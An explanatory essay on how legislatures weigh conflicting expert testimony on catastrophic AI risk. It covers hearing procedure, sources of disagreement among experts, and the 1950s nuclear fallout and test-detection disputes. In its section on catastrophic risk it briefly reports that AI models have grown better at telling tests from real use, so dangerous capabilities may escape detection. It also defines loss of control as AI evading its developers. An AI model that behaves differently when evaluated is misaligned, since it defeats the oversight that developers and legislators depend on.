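# When expert witnesses disagree: how claims about AI risk can be put before legislators

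## How do disputed scientific claims reach a legislature?

Legislatures often have to decide questions that depend on science, and the experts they consult sometimes contradict one another. A committee considering a law on artificial intelligence may hear one professor of computer science testify that coming systems could help someone kill thousands of people. A second professor, with an equally good record, may then testify that this is very unlikely. Most members have no training in the field and cannot rerun either professor's experiments, but they still have to vote on the law.

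The two professors disagree about *catastrophic AI risk*, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or systems that people can no longer control. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

Lawmakers need a narrower definition of AI risk. One American attempt is California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, which applies to companies that train the most capable models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text published by the policy database AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level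 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Other sources define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its loss-of-control scenarios involve systems that operate outside *anyone's* control, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If a model evaded its developer's monitoring for an afternoon and did great damage before engineers switched it off, the incident would arguably fit the Californian wording but not the international one. Two witnesses who disagree about whether an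 incident was a loss of control may therefore only be using different definitions.

### Who chooses the witnesses

Witnesses can testify before a committee of the US Congress only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite witnesses who all take the same side. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final choice.

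In the House of Representatives, a majority of the minority party's members on a committee can demand at least one day of the hearing for their own witnesses, and the Senate has a similar rule for nearly all its committees. Minority members rarely use these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the House rule a "backstop" because the majority usually agrees to invite the witnesses the minority asks for, since the minority could otherwise force an extra day. Even when the minority uses the rule, the chair sets the date and decides whether its witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and the committee majority judges what testimony is relevant.

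The two parties' staffs bargain over who sits on a panel, so the number of witnesses on each side is almost no indication of how many specialists hold each view. A committee can hear one witness on each side whether the field is evenly split or only a handful of specialists dissent.

Party interest also affects what kind of witness testifies. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. About one witness in twelve came from a university or think tank, while a quarter were federal officials and about 15% came from corporations and trade associations. Committees invited researchers at higher rates when there was no bill to consider. When a hearing concerned a specific bill, they turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could show who supported it. Ban and colleagues suggest that before a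 chair has committed to a text, there is no position to defend and members are freer to learn. If that is right, a scientist with an unwelcome finding has a better chance of being heard early on. But the pattern is an average over six decades and all subjects, so it is weak evidence about any one committee.

Divided government also affects who testifies. When the president belongs to the other party, committees hear fewer federal officials and more academics and think-tank staff. Ban, Park and You (2025) write in *How Congress Gathers Information*, their later summary for general readers, that legislators choose witnesses who fit their legislative goals and political interests.

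### What witnesses can say and members can ask

Witnesses submit a written statement before the hearing, at least a day ahead in the Senate and typically one or two days ahead in the House. At the hearing they summarize it aloud, commonly in five minutes. The written statement can include the data, error ranges and reasons for doubt, but five minutes is only enough for a conclusion and perhaps one argument for it. As a result, a disagreement that looks narrow and technical on paper can sound like disagreement about everything at the hearing.

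House witnesses from outside government must also disclose some of their interests. Their disclosure statement must include a curriculum vitae, related federal grants and contracts, related payments from foreign governments over the past 36 months, and any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with a stake in the subject (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The list leaves out private research grants and shareholdings. This is a gap for AI, since a witness could own stock in a developer, or be funded by a grant from a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, without having to disclose it under this rule.

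Each member may then question the witnesses for five minutes. That is very little time to find out why two scientists disagree, particularly as the scientists do not normally question each other. Chairs can help a little by seating opposing witnesses on one panel, or by arranging the order so that one can respond to another. House committees may also allow longer questioning, up to an hour divided equally between the parties, and may let staff ask the questions. In July 2025, ten House committees had standing rules for extended questioning by members. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee did not, but it could still vote to allow it case by case.

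Legislators sometimes use their question time at hearings to perform rather than to learn. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, examined hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and measured how much members grandstanded (roughly, spoke for show) and how much they engaged with the analysis. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially researchers from think tanks and especially on polarised issues. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis. A subject on which experts visibly disagree and the parties have taken sides is therefore unlikely to get careful questioning in public.

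Much of the work happens before the hearing. Staff read the written statements, summarise them and draft questions for each witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes. A well-prepared staff member may notice at this stage that two witnesses cite the same experiment for opposite conclusions. Few committee staff are specialists in the science, but they can call on Congress's support agencies, including the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal programmes and also writes technology assessments, a kind of report that the Office of Technology Assessment pioneered before Congress defunded it in the 1990s. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the agency's science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, and that the agency has produced 32 technology assessments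 since 2019. It also provided more than 90 quick consultations in 2024, some in as little as 24 hours. These consultations can include help in preparing for a hearing.

Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reports a survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise inside the legislature very important, and 24% were very satisfied with it. A later survey, the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), compared staff answers from 2022 and 2023 and found that this access may have improved.

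### Four sources of disagreement

Two experts can contradict each other even when neither has the science wrong. A committee that cannot tell why they disagree will ask the wrong questions.

Witnesses may disagree because they have *different evidence*. An employee of an AI company may have seen internal tests of an unreleased model, while an academic has worked only with the public version. Both can be reporting accurately. In that case, legislators could learn more by requesting documents than by questioning the witnesses further.

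Expert witnesses may have the same evidence and interpret it differently. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One witness will treat that as a warning, while another will point out that failing to rule something out is far from showing it. Neither misstates the test results, but they disagree about how much weight to give them.

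Witnesses can also agree about the present but make *different forecasts*. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. A witness who expects a plateau and one who expects acceleration could accept every measurement of today's systems and still give a committee opposite advice. Each can at least say what they expect to see within a year, so that the committee can check their predictions.

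Lastly, they may hold *different values*. Suppose both accept that a licensing rule would delay useful medical software by a year and cut the chance of a disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. One thinks the rule is obviously worth having, and the other thinks it is a waste. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is over a *value question*, about which outcomes matter and what risk is acceptable, rather than a *factual question* about what is or will be the case. Expertise in computer science gives a witness no special authority on value questions, which voters elect legislators to decide.

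Testimony mixes different kinds of claims. "The risk is too small to justify this bill" contains a reading of the evidence, a forecast and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and a witness can present all three in the same expert tone. Witnesses on both sides have done this in recent AI hearings.

### Why claims about catastrophic AI risk are hard to settle

Regulators can estimate the risk of flying because there have been millions of flights and some crashes, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. According to Computer Weekly's account of the 2026 international report, AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss-of-control scenarios, and there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might be. Experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, and with no cases to count, nobody can show which estimates are badly off. The absence of a catastrophe so far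 doesn't settle the dispute either, because both sides expected it. They disagree mostly about systems more capable than those people have used.

Evidence on AI risk goes out of date quickly, so testimony that was accurate when the witness wrote it can be wrong by the time a bill reaches a vote. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

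Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend how to resolve the dilemma, and how to weigh the two risks is partly a question of values.

Companies also hold much of the evidence, because they test unreleased models and see how their systems behave in internal use. California's law requires them to disclose some of it. According to AGORA's text of the law, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from models in internal use. The public-records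 law does not cover those submissions. From 2027, the legislature receives a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents. State officials may also send it individual incident reports, but do not have to.

Even full access would leave doubts. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A company witness might testify honestly that a model passed every test and still be wrong about what it can do.

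### The nuclear test ban as a comparison

Legislators faced a similar situation between 1954 and 1963, when American scientists argued in public over whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. Eminent scientists took both sides, and in 1963 senators heard rival experts before voting on a treaty. All four sources of disagreement were present. Scientists disagreed about how much harm came from *fallout*, the radioactive material that an explosion spreads through the air and that later settles on the ground. They also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could hide its tests, and about how much these concerns mattered compared with military advantage. Because the dispute is over, historians can compare what the witnesses told Congress with what happened afterwards, which nobody can yet do for AI.

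*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, concedes that "no historical case offers a perfect analogy", including its own example of the early nuclear weapons complex. One large difference is that secrecy around AI is largely corporate, while nuclear secrecy was imposed by the state. After the Second World War the US government held a legal monopoly on fissionable material, and whole categories of nuclear knowledge were secret by default. Officials used that secrecy against critics, and lawyers for scientists accused of disloyalty often could not see the relevant information. A legislature that wants evidence about AI has to get it from private firms, and must overcome trade-secret claims as well as security ones.

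The evidence also differs. Nuclear explosions had happened many times, and scientists on both sides could measure the radioactivity and tremors they produced, but disagreed about what the measurements meant. The scientists who now disagree about loss of control of AI have no comparable event to measure.

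## What did scientists disagree about in the fallout dispute?

The heaviest fallout from a nuclear explosion lands near the test site within hours. Finer particles from a small bomb come down within a few months, but a hydrogen bomb pushes some particles into the stratosphere, and these settle over the whole globe for years. According to Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, the most dangerous component is strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Because it resembles calcium chemically, the body builds it into bones and teeth, and in the bones it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells.

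Fallout became a public issue because of Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its yield was more than double what its designers had predicted. Caron's later article in Engineering & Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), describes what followed. Ash fell on inhabited islands and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles downwind, whose 23 crew members came home with severe radiation sickness. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible both for developing the country's bombs and for protecting the public from their radiation. At the end of March its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that the extra radiation reaching the United States was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Fall-Out* (1955) reported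 that the AEC released detailed fallout data only in February 1955, just after Ralph Lapp had published an article based on unclassified information.

Strauss's assurance angered Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at Caltech. In a 1954 address, Sturtevant said that even the smallest dose of radiation could almost certainly cause mutations, and that most mutations are harmful. He added that the gains from testing might be worth the risk, and that he was not arguing otherwise. Few of the scientists who later joined the dispute distinguished so clearly between whether fallout was harmful and whether testing was worth the harm.

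### Is there a safe dose?

On the *linear* view, harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, so a thousandth of the dose causes a thousandth of the cases. On the *threshold* view, the body can repair the damage from small doses, and a dose below some level harms nobody.

The difference matters most when a tiny dose reaches a huge number of people. Suppose 100 units of radiation give cancer to one person in a thousand. On the linear view, a tenth of a unit gives it to one person in a million, so if 100 million people each receive a tenth of a unit, 100 of them will get cancer from it. If there is a threshold at 10 units, none of them will.

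The scientists all accepted that large doses of radiation cause cancer. Geneticists also largely agreed that inherited mutations follow the linear rule, because Hermann Muller had found it in fruit flies in the 1920s and later experiments had confirmed it down to 25 roentgens, which was still thousands of times the yearly dose from fallout. (The roentgen, the rad and the rem are radiation units that are roughly interchangeable for fallout.)

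Scientists disagreed about whether small doses of radiation cause cancer in the people who receive them, and their expectations depended a good deal on their training. Doctors and toxicologists knew that the body copes with small amounts of most poisons, such as alcohol, so they expected a threshold below which radiation would not cause cancer. Geneticists suspected that a cancer could start from a mutation in a single cell, in which case even a small dose would carry some risk.

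### Lewis's paper and its critics

Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at Caltech, looked for an answer in human data. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed radiation hazards in 1956 but said very little about cancer. Lewis had written in 1955 that a linear relationship between radiation dose and leukaemia was unlikely, but he changed his mind as he worked through the numbers.

Lewis's paper, "Leukemia and Ionizing Radiation", appeared in Science in May 1957. He compared four groups: survivors of the atomic bombs, adults whose doctors had given them X-rays for a form of spinal arthritis, infants X-rayed for an enlarged thymus gland, and radiologists exposed at work. The groups had received very different doses in different ways, yet the leukaemia rate per unit of dose was about the same. He estimated two extra cases a year per million people for each rad they had received. He found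 no evidence of a threshold in the data, but didn't claim to have proved that there was none.

Lewis's paper drew two critical replies in 1958. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that the data were too poor to show the shape of the curve at low doses. Lewis had used one relation between distance and dose for both Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the bombs and the terrain differed. Kimball also found that the margins of error Lewis had labelled 95 per cent were really 90 per cent. But he added that the same data couldn't establish a threshold either, so his conclusion was closer to Lewis's than the tone of his article suggests.

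Austin Brues, who directed biological and medical research at Argonne National Laboratory, went further and called a linear relationship improbable. Lewis had put some bomb survivors in a low-dose group, with an average dose of about 50 rem. Brues's best point was that those in the group who developed leukaemia had suffered acute radiation sickness after the bombing, which suggested doses of at least 100 rem. If Brues was right, Lewis had even less low-dose evidence than he thought.

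Lewis believed that the AEC had prompted both men to attack his paper, and he never published a reply. Caron, who interviewed him at length, sympathises with him and treats the two articles mainly as attempts to create doubt. That seems unfair to what Brues said about doses, though Caron is right that none of the animal studies Brues cited dealt specifically with leukaemia. The review *Radiation Leukemogenesis. An Analysis of the Problem* partly supports each side. It estimates one to two cases per million people per year per rad at doses above about 100 roentgens, which is close to Lewis's estimate, but calls the data below that level inadequate for prediction.

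### The 1957 hearings

Ten days after Lewis's paper appeared, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened eight days of hearings on fallout. Its chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, wanted to separate what scientists knew from what they did not. The committee's *Outline for Open Hearings* (1957) listed the topics in advance and marked which ones witnesses should present aloud and which they should submit in writing. Holifield also had opposing scientists discuss the day's testimony together, which committees seldom do.

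Lewis testified on 3 June. He estimated that fallout at the 1957 rate would eventually cause about ten leukaemia deaths a year in the United States, and that it was then causing perhaps one to three. He called this an "exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but added that "it does correspond to somebody". He told the committee that he had only one small set of data for doses below 100 rem, and that it was his personal opinion that assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk in that range was prudent.

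Jacob Furth, president of the American Association for Cancer Research, had studied leukaemia for almost thirty years. In a written statement, he called it "mere speculation" to say that every dose, however small, causes cancer. Shields Warren, a pathologist and former head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, presented the statement for him and agreed with him. Hardin Jones of the University of California thought Lewis's estimate was, if anything, too low.

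At the round table, Ernest Pollard, a biophysicist at Yale, said that not much would be lost if policy assumed no threshold and one turned up later, but that a country that wrongly assumed a threshold would be "in trouble". Warren answered that policy should rest on the most probable case, which he took to be a threshold. They could have disagreed about this even if they had agreed completely about the evidence. Pollard was asking which mistake would be worse, and that is partly a question of values because it depends on how much the gains from testing are worth.

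The senators did find one weak spot by themselves. Warren had said that Lewis's claim about leukaemia from natural radiation was a reasonable assumption but not an established fact, and Senator John Bricker called it an educated guess. Senator Clinton Anderson then asked Warren whether the AEC's "safe" level of strontium-90 wasn't an educated guess too. Warren first said no, then admitted it was.

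The printed record was more than 2,000 pages long. In a 19-page summary, the subcommittee called whether a threshold exists "the great unknown" in research on the non-genetic effects of radiation.

### Two conclusions that are both true

The most useful testimony for a legislator probably came from Walter Selove, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania. He chaired a committee on radiation hazards for the Federation of American Scientists, and he read out its two conclusions:

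- Continued testing at the current rate would add a radiation hazard no greater than the hazard from other radiation that people normally encounter.
- This small added radiation, whatever its source, would cause many deaths.

The committee considered both conclusions scientifically correct and compatible. It observed that supporters of continued testing often stressed the first and ignored the second, while supporters of a ban did the reverse. It said that either statement alone was misleading. That September the Federation published the committee's report, *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), which its subtitle described as an attempt to reconcile divergent views.

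Lewis's figures show how both can be true. He assumed that fallout gave each American about 0.001 rad a year. Natural radiation from cosmic rays, rocks and soil gave about 0.1 rad. The table below multiplies each dose by 30 years of exposure, Lewis's two cases per million people per rad, and the 172 million people living in the United States. The 30-year figure is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the ten deaths a year that Lewis gave the committee.

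| | Fallout | Natural radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per person per year | 0.001 rad | 0.1 rad |
| Dose after 30 years | 0.03 rad | 3 rad |
| One person's yearly chance of leukaemia from it | 6 in 100 million | 6 in a million |
| Cases a year among 172 million people | about 10 | about 1,000 |

A supporter of testing could truthfully tell any American that fallout was a hundredth of the risk they already ran from natural radiation, and an opponent could truthfully say that it would kill ten Americans a year, and more people abroad. The opponent's claim depends on the linear view. If there is a threshold above 3 rad, both figures in the bottom row fall to zero. Selove thought that extending the line down to low doses was reasonable, but acknowledged that it was not certain.

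Nobody could settle the dispute by counting leukaemia cases. Lewis's estimates imply that the United States had roughly 10,000 cases a year, and chance alone would make that total vary by about 100 from year to year, so ten extra cases would be undetectable. When an official said, correctly, that nobody had observed any harm from fallout, the same would have been true whether or not the harm existed.

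Estimates of the harm also depended heavily on the dose a scientist assumed. Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist and Nobel laureate who campaigned against testing, applied Lewis's risk estimate to the whole world. In May 1957 he reasoned that 50 megatons of fission products, spread evenly, would give each person a leukaemia risk of five in a million, or 12,500 deaths among 2.5 billion people. A coming British test of about five megatons would cause a tenth as many, which he rounded to 1,000. In a book the next year he put the toll at 8,000 leukaemia deaths for each year of testing. Per person, that is about fifty times the rate Lewis had given Congress. Both men used the same risk per rad and assumed no threshold, so the difference must come almost entirely from their assumed doses.

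Lewis thought Pauling had exaggerated, because most fallout came down in the northern hemisphere and not evenly over the globe. Correcting this might not lower the total, since most people live in the north. A legislator who heard only the two totals could not have seen why they differed.

### How Pauling and Teller moved from facts to values

Pauling launched a petition against testing in May 1957. Some 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and it had more than 9,000 signatures from 43 countries when he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. It stated as a fact that every added amount of radiation damages people's health, and urged an international agreement to stop the tests. Pauling wrote to President Eisenhower that scientists with experience in the field were essentially unanimous about the general size of the effects. He wrote this in the same week that Furth,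 Warren and Lewis contradicted each other before Congress. George Beadle, who headed Caltech's biology division and shared many of Pauling's worries about radiation, objected that the signers claimed to speak for science when they should have said they were giving private opinions.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and who would testify against the test-ban treaty in 1963, answered the petition in Life magazine with his colleague Albert Latter. They argued that the risk from fallout was overrated. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* quotes their comparisons from Life and from the book they published that year: a luminous wristwatch could give its wearer far more radiation than fallout did, and worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being one ounce overweight. Each comparison concerns one person's risk and omits how many people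 share it, so together they reflect the Federation's first conclusion but not its second. They also make an unstated value judgement by treating fallout like a risk people choose, such as wearing a watch, when nobody outside the nuclear powers had chosen it.

The biochemist William Neuman reviewed Teller and Latter's book for the New Republic in *To Test or Not to Test* (1958). He multiplied out their own calculations, which the book had not done, and found that testing might cause some 2,000 cancers a year. He wrote that this seemed a great moral wrong, but that Teller and Latter were still right. Neuman and Pauling both expected deaths in the thousands but drew opposite conclusions about testing.

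Pauling and Teller debated live on KQED, San Francisco's public television station, on 20 February 1958. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, by Melinda Gormley and Melissae Fellet (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), describes the exchange. Pauling read out passages of the Life article he considered untrue or misleading, and estimated that testing at the current rate would harm 15,000 children a year through genetic mutations. Teller replied that nobody had proved any damage with "decent and clear statistics", and that small amounts of radiation might even be helpful. He spent most of his time on the Soviet Union, and said he was "more passionately fond of freedom" than he was opposed to killing. He had left Germany to escape the Nazis, and his native Hungary was under Soviet control.

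Pauling had explained his figure of 15,000 the previous October, in a talk that the American Cancer Society recorded as *Health Hazards Of Radiation* (1957). He reasoned that about 75 million children were born each year, and that 2 per cent of them, or 1.5 million, had serious defects because of faulty genes. If fallout raised that number by 1 per cent, there would be 15,000 more. He then said that the figure might be wrong, but that he would "fight just as hard" about 1,000. His view of testing did not depend much on the estimate, because it rested on a moral judgment that no military gain could justify harming even 1,000 children.

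Teller did the same less openly, often with a single adjective. In 1962, Pauling criticized a later magazine article of Teller's in notes for the physicist Hans Bethe, *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*. Teller had written that the effect of fallout was "insignificant". Pauling pointed out that this was an opinion about how much the harm mattered, and that Teller never gave the number of affected children, which would have let readers judge for themselves. The criticism is fair, but Pauling's own language needed the same care. In a November 1958 statement, he said that to order the test of a great bomb was to "sacrifice" 15,000 unborn children, which combined an estimate with a condemnation.

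### Was it healthy for them to argue so openly?

Gormley and Fellet think it was. They argue that neither man pretended to be detached, so viewers could easily see that they were hearing informed opinions shaped by personal values. They consider this arguably better than having experts pose as neutral, because a choice about nuclear testing is ultimately the public's to make.

When Strauss, the head of the agency that ran the tests, assured Americans in 1954 that fallout was harmless, he was presenting a convenient judgement as fact. Teller at least explained to KQED viewers why he feared the Soviet Union more than the strontium in fallout.

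But Gormley and Fellet give no evidence of what viewers took away, and their own account suggests a less flattering explanation. They write that Teller had the better presence on camera, and that Pauling's statistics and bland delivery did not connect. Viewers who knew each man's values still could not tell whether 15,000 was a sound estimate, or whether small doses might be good for people. Neither Pauling nor Teller had a reason to explain, as Selove had done, that the risk could be tiny for each person and still kill many. Time's *The Atom* gave magazine readers a similar picture, placing Pauling at one extreme of the controversy and Teller at the other.

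Lewis summarised his paper at the meeting that founded SANE, the main American campaign against testing, but declined to sign its newspaper advertisement. Caron argues that the campaign needed both Pauling, whom people listened to, and Lewis, whose figures they could trust because he stayed out of the politics. This seems more accurate than the case for open advocacy alone, because although Pauling and Teller were useful to the public as advocates, the public still needed numbers from someone without a stake in the outcome.

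### What later research found

The evidence increasingly supported Lewis over the following decades. Researchers gradually accepted that radiation causes cancer through mutations in body cells. By the 1990s, committees of the US National Academy of Sciences and the United Nations had found roughly linear relationships for several other cancers.

Later work did not settle what happens at the very low doses that most people received from fallout. According to the National Academies, scientists cannot define precisely how any effect of radiation varies with dose over a wide range of doses, so they mostly estimate the risk of low doses by extrapolating from higher ones. Lewis was sure that there was no threshold, but conceded that nobody could ever rule one out completely. Arms Control Wonk writes that Pauling was "right on the merits". That is reasonable if it means that fallout probably killed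 people, but it doesn't show that his totals were correct.

In 1957 radioactive iodine was a serious hazard that scientists had largely overlooked because it loses half its strength in eight days. But it fell on pastures, cows passed it into their milk, and children who drank the milk fresh concentrated it in their thyroid glands. In 1959 Lewis calculated that infants received about 18 times the thyroid dose of adults. Fallout was giving the thyroids of infants and young children one to two times as much radiation as natural sources did. The Federation's reassuring first conclusion held for the average person, but this made it doubtful for them.

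In 1962 Lewis told Congress that past tests might eventually cause between 80 and 1,600 thyroid cancers among 40 million American children. He warned that even if radiation were harmless below some threshold dose, the children would not necessarily be safe. Fallout was much heavier in some places than in others, and medical X-rays had already brought some children close to any plausible threshold, so a little more radiation could take them past it.

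## What happened when American and Soviet scientists tried to agree on test detection?

Besides the harm from fallout, the test-ban debate raised the scientific question of whether a country could break a ban in secret. If a bomb explodes in the air, other countries can collect and identify its fallout. A bomb that explodes deep underground may produce none, and the only sign that travels far is a tremor much like a small earthquake. A *comprehensive* ban, which would forbid all nuclear tests, therefore needed seismologists who could tell explosions from earthquakes.

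In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had argued that experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted in May. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely, and officials had not planned what should follow it.

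### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Dulles told the Americans to treat their task as "a purely scientific technical job". But, as Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the administration had chosen its three delegates partly for their opinions on a test ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, counted as neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side, which included a senior diplomat.

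In 30 sessions, the experts considered explosions in the air, under water, underground and in space. Underground explosions were the hardest to assess, because the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Rainier's signal barely stood out from the background noise at Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles away. Just before the conference, a Senate subcommittee had published 35 earth scientists' answers to a questionnaire on detection. Some said that monitors could detect underground tests, and others said that nobody knew enough to generalise.

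The most promising clue was the *first motion* of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every seismograph should first register a push. In an earthquake the rock slips, and some stations usually register a pull first. To use this clue, monitors need several stations close enough to record the start of the signal clearly.

The number of stations depended on how small a test they had to identify. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, describes the bargaining in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. The West calculated that identifying 1-kiloton tests worldwide would take about 650 control posts, while the Soviets proposed about 100. The West then suggested aiming for 5 kilotons, and the two sides settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. They estimated that this network would correctly identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton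 test. That would leave 20 to 100 a year in doubt, which inspectors might have to check on site. The network would detect underground 1-kiloton tests, but could seldom distinguish them from earthquakes.

The choice between 1 and 5 kilotons depended on how much military harm a small secret test could do and how much of that risk a government would accept, so it was not a scientific finding. Fisk tried hard to learn from Washington whether the risk was acceptable, but got no answer. He also suggested that the experts describe three possible networks, with the strengths and limits of each, and leave the choice to governments. Fedorov would agree only to a report that recommended one network.

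The experts concluded that an effective control system was "technically feasible", with the capabilities and limitations they had set out. Jacobson and Stein suspect that most people noticed that conclusion but missed the limitations. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October.

### The Hardtack II tests

That same month the United States finished Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests. Barth counts seven underground explosions among them, five of which produced significant seismic waves. The two largest were Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 22 (19 according to Jacobson and Stein).

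The new data showed American seismologists that they had probably overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. The seven stations they had relied on gave unusually high readings for the new explosions too, and they had left out of the average three stations at similar distances that had not registered Rainier. They lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so even this small correction meant that many more earthquakes resembled a test of a given size. First motion was also harder to see than the experts had assumed.

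On 5 January 1959 the Americans told the negotiators in Geneva that the number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would be at least ten times the 1958 estimate. This announcement may have been premature. The scientists who first briefed the Western diplomats had thought the changes were within experimental error, and some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee later felt that the committee had approved the new figures too hastily. The Federation of American Scientists reported in February that better instruments could make the planned network as reliable as the experts had originally estimated.

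Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the data. They then agreed to another meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group 2, which held 21 sessions between 25 November and 18 December 1959. Fedorov and Fisk again led their delegations.

### Two lines through the same explosions

The group's central quarrel was over how strong a tremor a bomb of a given size produces. Seismologists measure this as *magnitude*, on a scale where one extra unit means ground waves about ten times as large. Each side fitted a line to the American tests, with *M* for magnitude, *Y* for yield in kilotons, and logarithms to base 10:

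- American line: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet line: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so for a 1-kiloton test the American line gives 3.65 and the Soviet line gives 4.2. The logarithm of 22 is about 1.34, so for a 22-kiloton test such as Blanca the American line gives 3.65 + 1.34 = 4.99, and the Soviet line gives 4.2 + 0.89 = 5.09.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
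|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 22 kilotons | 4.99 | 5.09 | 0.10 |

The American and Soviet lines nearly meet for large tests but separate for small ones, which were the easiest to hide. At 1 kiloton, the Soviet line implies ground waves about three and a half times as large as the American line does. The two sides' measured averages for Blanca, 4.8 and 5.1, were further apart than the lines are at Blanca's yield.

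The difference greatly changed the number of earthquakes that monitors would have to rule out. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviets first said 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000. Much of this disagreement was about bombs, though a diplomat who saw only the totals would have thought it was about earthquakes.

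The lines explain only part of the gap. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 should multiply the count by about 3.5. That accounts for the difference between 7,400 and 25,000, but not for the larger one between 3,000 and 25,000. The rest must come from other assumptions, such as how often small earthquakes happen, which nobody knew much about. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said that the uncertainty in the worldwide estimates was larger than the change caused by the Hardtack data, and that Americans had probably overemphasised the issue.

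### Which data and which instruments?

The lines differed partly because the two sides used different data. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to drop the readings from two Californian stations, Woody and Barrett, which were far lower than other stations' readings for the same explosion. He also rejected every reading taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the test because he considered seismic signals at those distances unreliable. Carl Romney, a seismologist at the US Defense Department, replied that the Americans used all the data. The American mathematician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure.

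Riznichenko's principle was sound, since averaging does not remove an error that shifts many readings in the same direction. But he chose which readings to discard after seeing them, and Barth notes that the Soviets also excluded data from the smaller explosions. They therefore had to extrapolate their estimate for 1 kiloton from larger tests. The Americans had included a test of only 72 tons, so their line looks better supported at 1 kiloton.

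The two sides also used different magnitude scales, and seismologists had not settled how to convert between them. Both delegations cited the same two authorities, Charles Richter and Beno Gutenberg. Fedorov complained that the argument was turning into "horse-trading".

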